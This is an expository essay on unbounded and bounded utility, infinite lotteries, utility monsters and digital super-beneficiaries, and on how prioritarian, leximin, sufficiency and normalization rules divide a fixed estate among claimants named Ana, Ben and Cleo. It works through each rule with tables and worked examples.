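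Some short programs print extremely large numbers. If all programs are listed in order and B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n prints before it halts, then B grows faster than any computable function, so the payoffs can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. de Blanc used this to construct infinitely many hypotheses that fit all the data so far and for which utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge, so for a computable utility function, expected utility converges only if the function is bounded. More evidence doesn't solve the problem, because after any finite set of observations, infinitely many of these hypotheses still fit the data.

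de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compared to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than the family itself. Dropping that assumption is one way out. Others are to use a utility function that no computer could calculate, or to consider fewer hypotheses. de Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest.

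The agent could also apply a leverage penalty, which lowers the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how much is at stake in it. This has some justification when a stranger claims that your next choice will affect a trillion trillion people, since very few people could ever be in that position. Christiano objected that the penalty makes less sense for the hypothesis that the universe is huge. A huge universe could contain enormous numbers of people making ordinary decisions, none of whom would need to be in such a rare position.

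The penalty has another drawback for an agent that serves several claimants, because it makes the agent's beliefs depend on what those claimants value. A hypothesis about a vast supply of resources has enormous stakes for Cleo and almost none for Ana, who is satisfied at 20 units, so the agent would have to consider the hypothesis less likely because it serves Cleo.

### Keeping the preference and dropping the principle

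Another reply is to accept infinite lotteries but reject dominance for them. Rules that work for finite gambles may not apply to a gamble that is better than all of its own prizes. Before the coin lands, a St. Petersburg ticket is better than any result it could have, so an unrestricted sure-thing rule would make the ticket better than itself. Anyone who gives this reply must treat Lin's wasted trip as acceptable and allow that a mixture of lotteries all better than X₀ may not be better than X₀.

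Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a version of this reply against McGee, holding that the utility function is "not up for grabs". He argued that if a way of making decisions leads to losses for people who love life without limit, they should change how they decide and keep what they value. As an example of such a preference, he said he would not take an 80.0001 percent chance of living N years, for any finite N, over an 80 percent chance of living forever plus a 0.0001 percent chance of living a googolplex years.

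That example doesn't require unbounded utility. Someone could assign a utility of at most 1 to any finite life and 2 to living forever. The first option would then be worth at most 0.800001 and the second at least 1.6, so this person would make Yudkowsky's choice with utilities that never exceed 2. But the general point doesn't depend on the example, because many people seem to value extra lives or extra years without any limit they could name.

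Christiano replied that even if the utility function isn't open to revision, our intuitions about it are. Some people feel sure that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Showing them that these judgments are inconsistent gives them a reason to reconsider, however strongly they feel about each one. Christiano conceded that unbounded utility is a less clear case.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel blames decision theory instead. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people can do without the theory, as they did for most of history, and can set it aside when enormous values produce paradoxes. This is reasonable for a person with good judgment to fall back on, but less useful to someone designing an automated agent, who has to specify what it will do.

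"Incoherent" seems too strong for unbounded utility as such. A linear preference breaks no rule as long as each gamble has finitely many outcomes. But the theorems rule out extending it to every conceivable lottery while keeping all the principles that make expected utility attractive.

### The price of a bound

A bounded utility function avoids all these contradictions, but it leads to some strange choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

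Here is how far four people would go if each accepts a swap whenever it raises their expected utility, where x is the number of years:

| Utility function | Swaps accepted | Ticket they end up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x) | 1 | 10 years, 99.9% |
| 1 − e^(−x/1000) | 4 | 10,000 years, 99.6% |
| log(1 + x) | about 1,000 | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, 37% |
| x | all 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, under 1 in 10²¹ |

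Someone with linear utility is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because they would trade any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite prize. For people who maximize expected value, being reckless is equivalent to having utility with no upper bound. Someone with logarithmic utility stops accepting this devil's offers only because the prizes grow too slowly.

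The two bounded holders are timid. The first turns down a 99.8 percent chance of 100 years to keep a 99.9 percent chance of 10 years. Both functions have the same upper limit of 1, yet one holder wants a thousand times more life than the other before settling. Anyone who says that utility is bounded therefore also has to justify how quickly it approaches the bound, and the theorems don't help with that.

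Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of value must be timid, be reckless, or give up transitivity, the rule that an option better than B must also be better than everything B improves on. They find all three unpalatable. Suppose someone's utility has an upper limit, and 10 billion happy years bring them very close to it. One coin flip gives them those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives them 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and adds one second to the misery on tails. They may well choose the first, because the extra years are worth almost nothing to them.

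If the bound applies to the value of the whole world, the value of helping people also depends on things the agent can't affect. Good lives in a distant galaxy long ago might have brought the total so close to the bound that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add very little. A bound doesn't reliably prevent long-shot bets either. An agent in a near-perfect society might pass up a modest benefit to everyone alive for a bet that helps a few people only in the unlikely event that the history books are wrong and the past was terrible, because only then is there much value left to gain.

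Even McGee, who devised the Dutch book, thought it unreasonable to insist on a bound. In a passage that Russell and Isaacs quote, McGee points out that a person with bounded utility would give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today if the happiness began far enough in the future.

An agent can also avoid recklessness by ignoring very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas say a workable version gives almost no weight to the most extreme outcomes at either end of a gamble once their combined probability falls below some threshold. But then creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just under the threshold is no better than creating a single one with a probability just over it.

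### One unbounded claimant among many

An agent that adds up many people's utilities becomes reckless if even one of those people is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas show this for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, using a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved about a social planner. If the planner and every individual maximize expected utility, and the planner prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, then the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, with positive weights. If one of those functions has no upper bound, the sum has none either, unless someone else's losses cancel out the gains.

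Suppose the agent can give Ana 20 units of utility, Ben 60 and Cleo 20, for a total of 100. It could instead take a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of giving Cleo 200 million units and otherwise leaves all three with nothing. The gamble has an expected total of 200, so an agent that maximizes the expected sum takes it, and all three almost certainly end up with nothing. This is capture through tiny probabilities, which differs from the capture that can occur when the agent knows exactly what each division will produce.

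Giving Cleo less weight doesn't remove the problem. If the agent counts each unit of Cleo's utility as a thousandth of a unit, a prize a thousand times larger has the same effect. Capping Cleo's utility does help, but how much depends on the cap. With a cap of 1,000, a gamble for Cleo needs more than a 10 percent chance of success to beat a sure total of 100. With a cap of a billion, a chance slightly above one in ten million is enough.

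None of this can happen if the agent has 100 units to divide and knows that there will never be more. A one-in-a-million chance of getting all 100 units is then worth at most 0.0001 to Cleo. Nobody can build X∞ or a St. Petersburg ticket from 100 units, because the prizes can't keep doubling. The theorems therefore give the agent no reason to dismiss Cleo's preference as incoherent in this case.

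It matters that the agent knows the limit. Suppose it thinks there is a ½ chance that the estate is 200 units, a ¼ chance that it is 400, a ⅛ chance that it is 800, and so on. Every possible estate is finite, but the expected size is infinite, so a promise to give Cleo all of it is a St. Petersburg gamble. An AI system that manages a fixed computing budget doesn't face this problem, but one that plans for the resources of a universe of unknown size might face it.

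## Why does maximizing total satisfaction give everything to one claimant?

An agent that knows it has exactly 100 units to divide faces no infinite gambles, but it may still give all 100 to Cleo. Nozick gave the classic warning in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined utility monsters, which get "enormously greater gains in utility" from any sacrifice of others than those others lose. Each sacrifice raises the total, so a utilitarian would apparently have to feed everyone to the monster, which Nozick found unacceptable. He was examining a position that maximizes the total happiness of all living beings but forbids sacrificing people for anyone else's benefit. He added that this position would treat animals too badly if people were in the monster's position with respect to them, always gaining more from an animal's death than the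 animal loses, as they might be.

Total satisfaction is highest when no unit of resources would add more by going to someone else. Suppose the next unit would add 2 to Cleo's utility and 1 to Ben's. Moving a unit from Ben to Cleo then raises the total by 1, however much Cleo already has and however little Ben has. The agent keeps moving units until no move would raise the total.

Among ordinary people, the same procedure tends to spread resources out, because someone with very little usually gains more from the next unit than someone with a lot. As the forum post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* explains, this is why utilitarians tend to favor equality even though they don't value equality itself. The monster's returns don't diminish, so this reason for sharing doesn't apply to it.

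### How much Cleo has to gain

On the scales used so far, Cleo gains 1 per unit, as do Ana and Ben until they have enough. The total is therefore 100 whether Ana gets 20, Ben 60 and Cleo 20, or Cleo gets everything. A small change in Cleo's rate breaks the tie. If she gains 2 per unit, giving her all 100 units produces the highest total, 200, while satisfying Ana and Ben first produces only 120. If she gains 0.5 per unit, the best division is again 20, 60 and 20, for a total of 90, while giving her everything produces 50. Raising her rate from 0.99 to 1.01 raises her share from 20 units to 100.

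Cleo is insatiable at every one of these rates, so insatiability alone doesn't cause capture. Other utility functions for Cleo show what does:

| Cleo's utility | Insatiable? | Ana and Ben together | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | Yes | 80 | 20 |
| 2(1 − e^(−x)) | Yes | 80 | 20 |
| 50 log(1 + x) | Yes | 51 | 49 |
| 1,000 log(1 + x) | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| 2x | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| 2x up to 10,000 units, then flat | No | 0 | 100 |

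Maximizing total satisfaction gives everything to one claimant when she gains more from each additional unit than anyone else would, until the units run out. If her gain per unit never falls and starts higher than everyone else's, the others get nothing, however large the supply. But a claimant whose gains diminish steeply can also take everything if the first units are worth enough to her, and so can one who could be fully satisfied but needs more than is available.

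A large share for Cleo isn't always a problem. If the estate were 1,000 units and she gained 0.5 per unit, she would get 920, but Ana and Ben would have everything they wanted. Maximizing the total can also leave Cleo with nothing. This would happen with an estate of 100 if she gained 0.5 per unit and one more person like Ben joined the original three, because the satiable claimants would want 140 units between them.

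All of this assumes that the agent can compare Cleo's gains with Ana's and Ben's, which their choices alone don't allow it to do.

### Could there be a utility monster?

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) calls Nozick's monster "a deep impossibility". Suppose billions of people live on starvation rations so that one being can have everything else. A small fraction of that being's resources would relieve enormous misery, so for the total to be higher anyway, its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as that of anyone we know. Parfit compared this to the difference between the best human life and the life of a barely conscious creature such as an oyster. He thought we couldn't imagine the monster's life even dimly, which makes our reaction to the case less reliable. If we could imagine it, the monster might seem godlike, and we might feel less sure of our right to equality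 with it. Still, he accepted that even a deeply impossible case can partly test a moral principle.

A comment on *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* uses an ordinary person's preferences to measure how good the monster's life is. That life is good enough if the person would accept near-certain misery for a one-in-seven-billion chance of living it. A person with bounded utility might refuse that gamble no matter how good the monster's life was.

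Parfit's reply concerns how well off the monster is, but the allocation that maximizes total utility depends only on how much each unit adds. Cleo gets the whole estate by gaining 2 per unit, even though her utility of 200 is little more than three times the 60 that Ben could reach. If we subtracted 1,000 from her utility, she would be far worse off than Ana and Ben, and maximizing the total would still give her everything. Nozick's case is harder to bring about because a monster that already has nearly everything would have to gain more from the next loaf than a starving person would.

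Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, uses a monster that starts out badly off to argue that Nozick's objection is weaker than it looks. Extra centuries of good life for a monster might not outweigh everyone else's interests. Chappell notes that it seems irrational to swap a guaranteed 50 more good years for an even chance of 100 or immediate death, perhaps because people can complete their most important projects within a normal lifespan. But the badness of suffering has no such limit. Chappell therefore imagines an unkillable being in constant agony. Any resource that could spare a human a week of mild suffering could spare this being a year of torture.

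Chappell finds it very plausible that the suffering being should get all of those resources if they don't yet belong to anyone. He is less sure about cases where people would have to give up their own resources or even their lives, but he still thinks the utilitarian answer is defensible. So it isn't always wrong for one claimant's interests to outweigh everyone else's. Chappell suggests that people who object to Nozick's monster either haven't managed to imagine it or believe that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. The second explanation is more relevant to Cleo, because she isn't described as suffering and her hundredth unit counts as much in the sum as Ana's first.

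Parfit imagined a population, Z, so large that its total happiness exceeds that of a smaller population with excellent lives, even though each life in Z is barely worth living. He described Z as another utility monster, but one that we can imagine, unlike a single monster, because we only have to picture an ordinary poor life and then a great many of them. Finite resources would prevent anyone from actually maximizing happiness this way, but Parfit thought this was merely a technical obstacle.

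A large number of claimants can also make up for diminishing returns. Suppose each claimant's utility is log(1 + x), where x is the amount they have. If one claimant has 100 units, another unit adds only about 0.01. But if a thousand claimants share the 100 units equally, each has a tenth of a unit, and more resources still add utility at a rate of about 0.91 per unit. Together they are almost equivalent to one claimant with linear utility.

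### Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom argue that population size is only one of several ways in which digital minds could gain more from resources than people do. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, since calling someone a monster is potentially offensive. They list nine routes:

| Route | How it might work |
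|---|---|
| Reproduction | Anyone with enough hardware could copy digital minds very quickly |
| Cost of living | The energy that sustains one human for a month might run ten digital minds for a year |
| Speed | Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year |
| Balance of pleasure and pain | Designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasures |
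| Range of pleasure | Some minds might feel pleasures more intense than any human can |
| Cheap preferences | A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist |
| Strong preferences | A mind might want things more strongly than any human does |
| Other goods | A mind might surpass humans in knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue |
| Size | Giant or tiny minds might produce more well-being per unit of resources than human-sized ones |

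Not all of these would produce a claimant like Cleo. Faster hardware might, because Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from speeding up a mind to be nearly linear until the hardware nears its technological limits. But a mind that only wants fourteen stars to exist is already satisfied and would use nothing beyond the hardware it runs on.

The argument that pleasures could be more intense relies on evolution. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure. Engineers could perhaps design minds whose pleasures are as strong as the worst pains.

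Mathers doubts several of these routes in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020). The most intense possible pleasure might be the same for every conscious being. A mind that never tires of one pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if a good one requires a balance of different things. Mathers also thinks Shulman and Bostrom give little reason to believe that any mind could have superhumanly strong preferences.

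Mathers first objects that the paper conflates one being that outweighs us with many beings that together outweigh us. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but fast reproduction doesn't make any individual more efficient at turning resources into well-being. It shows only that there would be a lot of digital minds, not that they would be more efficient as a group than humans. Mathers allows that the passage on reproduction may be in the wrong section.

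The example supports Mathers. Suppose we replace Cleo with a thousand digital minds that each gain 0.5 from every unit. They outnumber Ana and Ben five hundred to one, yet maximizing the sum still gives Ana 20 and Ben 60. If each gained 2 per unit, they would get everything, but so would one of them alone. Group size affects the allocation when returns diminish, because a larger group can absorb more units before its gain per unit falls. Briggs and Nolan's *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes a case in which, on one theory of personal identity, a single person could have a monster's claim by later splitting into many.

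Shulman and Bostrom argue that the problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism, because the effects of several widely accepted principles depend on how many individuals there are. If every digital mind had the same right to a basic income as every human, a fast-growing population of them could quickly exhaust the budget. An equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent the money wherever it produced the greatest benefit, the money would go to digital minds, since the amount that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Equal voting rights would also give a large digital majority control over taxes and property. Limiting how fast digital minds reproduce would conflict with a freedom that people claim for themselves.

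Mathers replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this is unfair to those who don't qualify. A state could likewise pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. This answers the complaint about unfairness, but it works only while the budget can cover everyone's needs, and no fixed budget can do that if the number of claimants keeps growing.

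### Giving more weight to the worse off

One response to capture by a single claimant is prioritarianism, which still adds up well-being but counts a gain for more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as ranking outcomes by the sum of g(w), where w is each person's lifetime well-being and g is a function that always rises but gets less steep, as the square root does. With the square root, raising someone's well-being from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05.

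How much priority this gives to the worse off depends on g. The encyclopedia entry describes a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a parent must choose between a suburb that is better for a healthy child and a city where a sick child can get treatment. Parfit assigned the healthy and the sick child well-being of 25 and 9 in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. The plain sum favors the suburb by 34 to 30. Adding square roots also favors the suburb, by 8 to about 7.6, and so does adding logarithms. Favoring the city requires a function that bends more sharply, such as −1/w, which favors it only narrowly.

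If Cleo instead gains 2 per unit and the agent maximizes the sum of the square roots of the three utilities, it gives Ana 20 units, Ben about 26.7 and Cleo about 53.3. When Ben has b units and Cleo has c, the next unit adds about 1/(2√b) to the sum if it goes to Ben and 1/√(2c) if it goes to Cleo. These amounts are equal when Cleo has twice as much as Ben. Ana would get as much as Ben, but she needs only 20.

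If Cleo gains k per unit, adding the square roots of satisfaction gives her k times as much as any claimant who gains 1 per unit and doesn't yet have enough. At 100 per unit she gets about 98 of the 100 units, so she still takes nearly everything once her rate is high enough. Adding logarithms instead prevents this here. If Cleo gets c units, the logarithm of her satisfaction is log(kc), which equals log k + log c, and log k is the same however the agent divides the units. Ana gets 20 units and the other two get 40 each, whatever Cleo's rate.

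The most extreme priority goes to the worst off alone. Maximin chooses the division that makes the worst-off claimant as well off as possible. Leximin, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines, breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off claimant, then the third, and so on. Here is what each rule gives Ana, Ben and Cleo, in that order:

| Rule | Cleo gains 0.1 per unit | Cleo gains 2 | Cleo gains 100 |
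|---|---|---|---|
| Add utilities | 20, 60, 20 | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Add square roots | 20, 60, 20 | 20, 26.7, 53.3 | 1, 1, 98 |
| Add logarithms | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 40, 40 |
| Leximin | 8.3, 8.3, 83.3 | 20, 53.3, 26.7 | 20, 60, 20 |

Leximin protects Ana and Ben when Cleo gains a lot from each unit, but not when she gains very little. If she gains 0.1 per unit, she needs ten times as many units as each of them to be equally well off, so the agent gives her 83.3 units and all three have a utility of 8.3. If she gains 0.01 per unit, she gets 98 units and Ana and Ben get about one each. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of their utilities produces the same division when she gains 100 per unit.

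This is the "bottomless pit" objection to the philosopher John Rawls's principle, often called maximin, that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged (*A Theory of Justice*, 1971). The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a medical version in 1973. Some treatments might barely keep people alive and cost so much that they would impoverish everyone else, yet maximin seems to require them.

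Rawls's own principle partly avoids the problem, because it compares people's shares of goods such as income and wealth instead of their satisfaction. Cleo then can't demand more than Ben on the grounds that each unit does little for her. But the principle also rules out that claim from someone who benefits little from each unit because of an illness.

Milder forms of priority have a similar weakness when one claimant is far enough below the rest. Chappell credits the philosopher Theron Pummer with the idea of a Priority Monster, who is so much worse off than everyone else that relieving them even slightly could justify great harm to the rest of us.

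Prioritarians also have trouble with large populations. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* discusses the charge that they must welcome spreading the same well-being over more people. If each person's well-being counts as its square root, one person at 100 adds 10 to the sum, while a hundred people at 1 add 100. If a hundred Cleos replaced the one, each gaining 2 per unit, they would get about 99 units between them, and Ana and Ben would get about half a unit each. An upper limit on g would cap what any one being could add to the sum, but a large enough crowd could still add any amount.

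### Thresholds

Sufficiency views set a threshold of well-being and give people below it absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the agent first maximizes a prioritarian score that ignores well-being above the threshold, then breaks ties by the plain sum of well-being above it.

Suppose the threshold is a utility of 20 and Cleo gains 2 per unit. Ana and Ben each need 20 units to reach it and Cleo needs 10, which leaves 50 units. Cleo gains more than Ben from each remaining unit, so she gets all 50. Ana and Ben end up with 20 units each and Cleo with 60.

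If Cleo gains only 0.1 per unit, she would need 200 units to reach the threshold. Once Ana and Ben reach it, Cleo gets everything else because she is the only one still below it. If the agent uses square roots for the first score, Ana and Ben again get 20 units each and Cleo gets 60. Compared with giving Ben 60 and Cleo 20, this lowers Ben's utility by 40 to raise Cleo's from 2 to 6.

Ana and Ben do at least get 20 units each whether Cleo gains 2 per unit or 0.1. Maximizing the sum gives them nothing at the higher rate, and leximin gives them only 8.3 each at the lower one. The main objection to sufficiency views is that their priority is absolute, so the smallest gain to someone just below the threshold outranks any gain to someone just above it. It is hard to see why 20 should matter so much more than 19 or 21.

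The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), applied the word "satiable" to moral principles rather than preferences. A principle is satiable if we can meet its demands completely. "Everyone should have enough to eat" is satiable, while "make people as happy as possible" is not, because people could always be happier. Raz thought satiable principles explained much of what looks like a concern for equality. On this view, we are troubled that some people are hungry, not that others have more food.

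An agent that follows only satiable principles can do everything it owes Cleo without ever satisfying her. It still has to decide which of her wants count as needs, and the principles don't determine how it should use what is left after it meets everyone's needs. If those needs take 50 of the 100 units, Ben and Cleo both have a use for the other 50.

### Limits on adding

Some philosophers object to adding up gains and losses across people. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him immediately only by interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thought they should interrupt the match however many people are watching. On views like this, small losses to many people can't outweigh a grave loss to one. An agent with such a view wouldn't take Ana's 20 units to give each of a million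 digital minds a tiny fraction of a unit.

But Nozick's monster is a single being with a lot to lose, so refusing to add up satisfaction across claimants doesn't necessarily protect others from it. Suppose an agent minimizes the largest individual loss, comparing what each claimant gets with what they would have if they received the whole estate. If Cleo gains 2 per unit, the agent gives Ana nothing, Ben 20 units and Cleo 80. Ben and Cleo then each lose 40 in satisfaction, and Ana loses 20. To treat Ana better, the agent would also have to consider how well off each claimant ends up, as prioritarians do.

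Refusing to add gains across people can also leave everyone worse off if the agent does it repeatedly. Suppose there are 1,001 people, and the agent can either raise one person's utility by 20 or raise everyone else's by 0.04. The small gains add up to 40, but an agent that refuses to add them chooses the single gain of 20. If it faces this choice 1,001 times, with a different person eligible for the large gain each time, everyone gains 20 in total. If it had chosen the small gains every time, everyone would have gained 40.

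Another idea is that an agent should spread benefits widely even when one claimant both needs them more and gains more from them. Chappell considers a being with a well-being of −220 and nine others at −200. Ten resources are available, and each would add two points for the worst-off being or one point for anyone else. Giving all ten to the worst-off being leaves everyone at −200, a total gain of 20. Giving one to each being leaves the worst off at −218 and the others at −199, a total gain of 11. Some people prefer the second division, but Chappell thinks it unfair to treat beings with unequal needs identically. That reply is strongest where the claimant is worse off, and it doesn't support Cleo's claim if Cleo already has plenty.

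### Weighing groups instead of individuals

Giving less weight to gains for individuals who are already well off does little to protect humans from replacement by new minds. Suppose an agent could replace a human whose well-being is 1 with ten digital minds whose well-being is 100 each. If the agent adds up the square roots of individual well-being, the human contributes 1 and the replacements contribute 100. In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong proposed group prioritarianism, which adds up well-being within each group and then applies a function that gives less weight to further gains as the group's total grows. Once digital minds as a group are very well off, further gains for them count for less than keeping humans.

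How much humans get depends heavily on the function. With square roots, humans get about 0.1 percent of the resources if digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, and about 0.01 percent if they are 10,000 times as efficient. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that smaller share for humans in a possible compromise. With logarithms, each group gets half, whatever the difference in efficiency.

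The main difficulty is deciding who belongs to which group. The view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and ordinary utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group. Hong suggests that a distinction between groups matters when it helps explain large differences in their well-being, but leaves a full theory for later.

The choice of groups can also greatly affect how much the people in them get. With square roots and Cleo gaining 2 per unit, Ana and Ben get 46.7 units between them if all three claimants count separately. Ana and Ben get only 33.3 between them if they form one group and Cleo another, although nobody's preferences have changed.

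## Can everyone's preferences be put on an equal scale?

An agent that maximizes total satisfaction gives Cleo the whole estate if each unit adds 2 to her satisfaction, but only 20 units if each adds 0.5. She would make the same choices either way, so observing her can't show which number is right.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The best-known argument for adding utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, about a planner and individuals who all maximize expected utility. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out a version with two further premises:

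- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does the planner, and if someone also prefers p, the planner prefers p.
- Independent Prospects: for each individual, there are two lotteries between which only that individual has a preference.

The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum, where every weight w is positive and c is a constant:

v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

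Two coin flips show why the planner has to add up the value of helping each person. The first gives 20 units to Ana on heads and 20 to Ben on tails. The second gives 20 units to each of them on heads and nothing to either on tails. Ana and Ben each have a half chance of 20 units in both flips, so they are indifferent between them, and Strong Pareto requires the planner to be indifferent too. Helping both must therefore be worth as much to the planner as helping Ana alone plus helping Ben alone. Anyone who prefers one flip, perhaps because it always gives Ana and Ben the same amount, has to give up one of the premises.

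Prioritarians who add square roots also have to give up a principle, because their rule can reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo could each have 9 units for sure, or a single coin flip could give all three of them either 20 units or nothing. All three prefer the flip, which averages 10 units each, but the sum of square roots favors the sure 9.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A planner can give Cleo twice as much weight as Ana or Ben, or half as much, and still satisfy every premise. Doubling Cleo's weight has the same effect as doubling her utility function, so calling her preference twice as intense is just choosing a weight. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that a planner could give someone almost no weight (though not zero) for having "bad taste", or extra weight for being in a minority, without violating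 Harsanyi's premises.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the more basic objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off that person is. If well-being is the square root of that utility, for example, a planner who adds up utilities isn't adding up well-being.

### From worst to best

Normalization tries to supply the missing weights by putting every utility function on a common scale. Range normalization gives each person's worst option a value of 0 and their best option a value of 1:

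normalized u(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

Choosing the option with the highest sum of these values is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for combining preferences. One of Arrow's axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives, prevents the choice between two options from depending on what people think of any others. Dhillon and Mertens argued that taking intensity into account requires dropping this axiom, because the strength of a preference for one option over another shows only in comparisons with other options.

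Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, illustrate this with five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's scale covers only these two options, the four outvote the fifth. If it also includes outcomes in which one of the four would die, the extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of the scale for each of the four, and saving the fifth child wins easily.

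Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by how much it would change the chance of getting one's best outcome. For Ana, going from 10 to 20 units is as good as going from a 50 percent to a 100 percent chance of her best outcome. For Cleo, who could use all 100 units, the same increase is as good as going from a 10 percent to a 20 percent chance. They also add an impartiality axiom. The planner should be indifferent between two lotteries if two people disagree about them, their preferences are equally strong and nobody else cares. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this makes all the weights equal. A loss of 10 units for Ana would then balance a gain of 50 for Cleo.

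Karni and Weymark treat people as though they had the same capacity for well-being. This is an ethical assumption, not a claim that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them. They acknowledge that their reasons for measuring preference strength this way are contentious.

The choice of scale can also change ordinary economic policy. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the law required a single price. Total consumer surplus, which is how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did, is $71,250 with separate prices and $82,500 with a single price, but the single price reduces the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500. If we divide each group's surplus by what it would be if the monopolist sold at cost, the single price lowers the students' result from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises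 the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the normalized sum is therefore higher with separate prices.

### Measuring spread instead

Range normalization depends only on each person's highest and lowest ratings. Suppose one person rates five options at 1 and five at 0, and another rates one option at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. Their ratings have the same range, but most choices matter much less to the second person.

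Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose variance normalization, which takes all the options into account. It divides utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average:

normalized u(x) = (u(x) − average u) / (standard deviation of u)

In the example, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22, so variance normalization more than doubles the second person's weight relative to the first's.

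Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two arguments that this gives everyone an equal say. One starts from a person who is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on the decision. The further someone's utility function is from indifference, the more say they have. If we treat a person's ratings of n options as a point in n-dimensional space, the straight-line distance to the nearest indifferent function is proportional to the standard deviation. Measuring distance by the largest single difference leads to range normalization instead, so this argument depends on which distance is appropriate.

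The other argument is based on voting power. Giving one person slightly more weight, without knowing what anyone else wants, might change the decision in a way that benefits that person. Under certain assumptions, variance normalization is the only method that makes this expected benefit, measured on the normalized scale, the same for everyone. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, the argument leads to a different method, which equalizes the average difference between pairs of options.

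Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favor variance because both arguments support it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by someone who worked with them on the problem, describes the work as having failed in a certain sense, because no method clearly stood out.

### Cleo comes last

To apply these methods to the example, suppose each claimant could receive anything from 0 to 100 units, with every amount equally likely. The table compares the value of a unit that Ana or Ben can still use with the value of a unit for Cleo.

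| Claimant | Range | Value of a unit after range normalization (Cleo = 1) | Standard deviation | Value of a unit after variance normalization (Cleo = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 5 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Ben | 60 | 1.7 | 19.9 | 1.5 |
| Cleo | 100 | 1 | 28.9 | 1 |

Both methods serve Ana first, then Ben, then Cleo, so they get 20, 60 and 20 units. Normalization prevents Cleo from capturing the estate by having large utility numbers. If she gained 100 per unit, her range and standard deviation would also be 100 times as large, and dividing by either would cancel the change.

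But Cleo now comes last for a different reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, each unit takes her only a hundredth of the way to her best option. Anyone with diminishing returns gains more than that from their first units. If one more person like Ben joins, Cleo gets nothing, however much she gains per unit.

Cleo comes last because each unit moves her only a little way up her scale, not because she is insatiable. If her utility were log(1 + x), her first units would move her much further, and range normalization would give her about 12 of the 100 units even with the extra claimant. A satiable person who needed exactly 100 units would be treated the same as the linear Cleo. As long as the scale stops at 100, the agent can say it applies the same rule to everyone.

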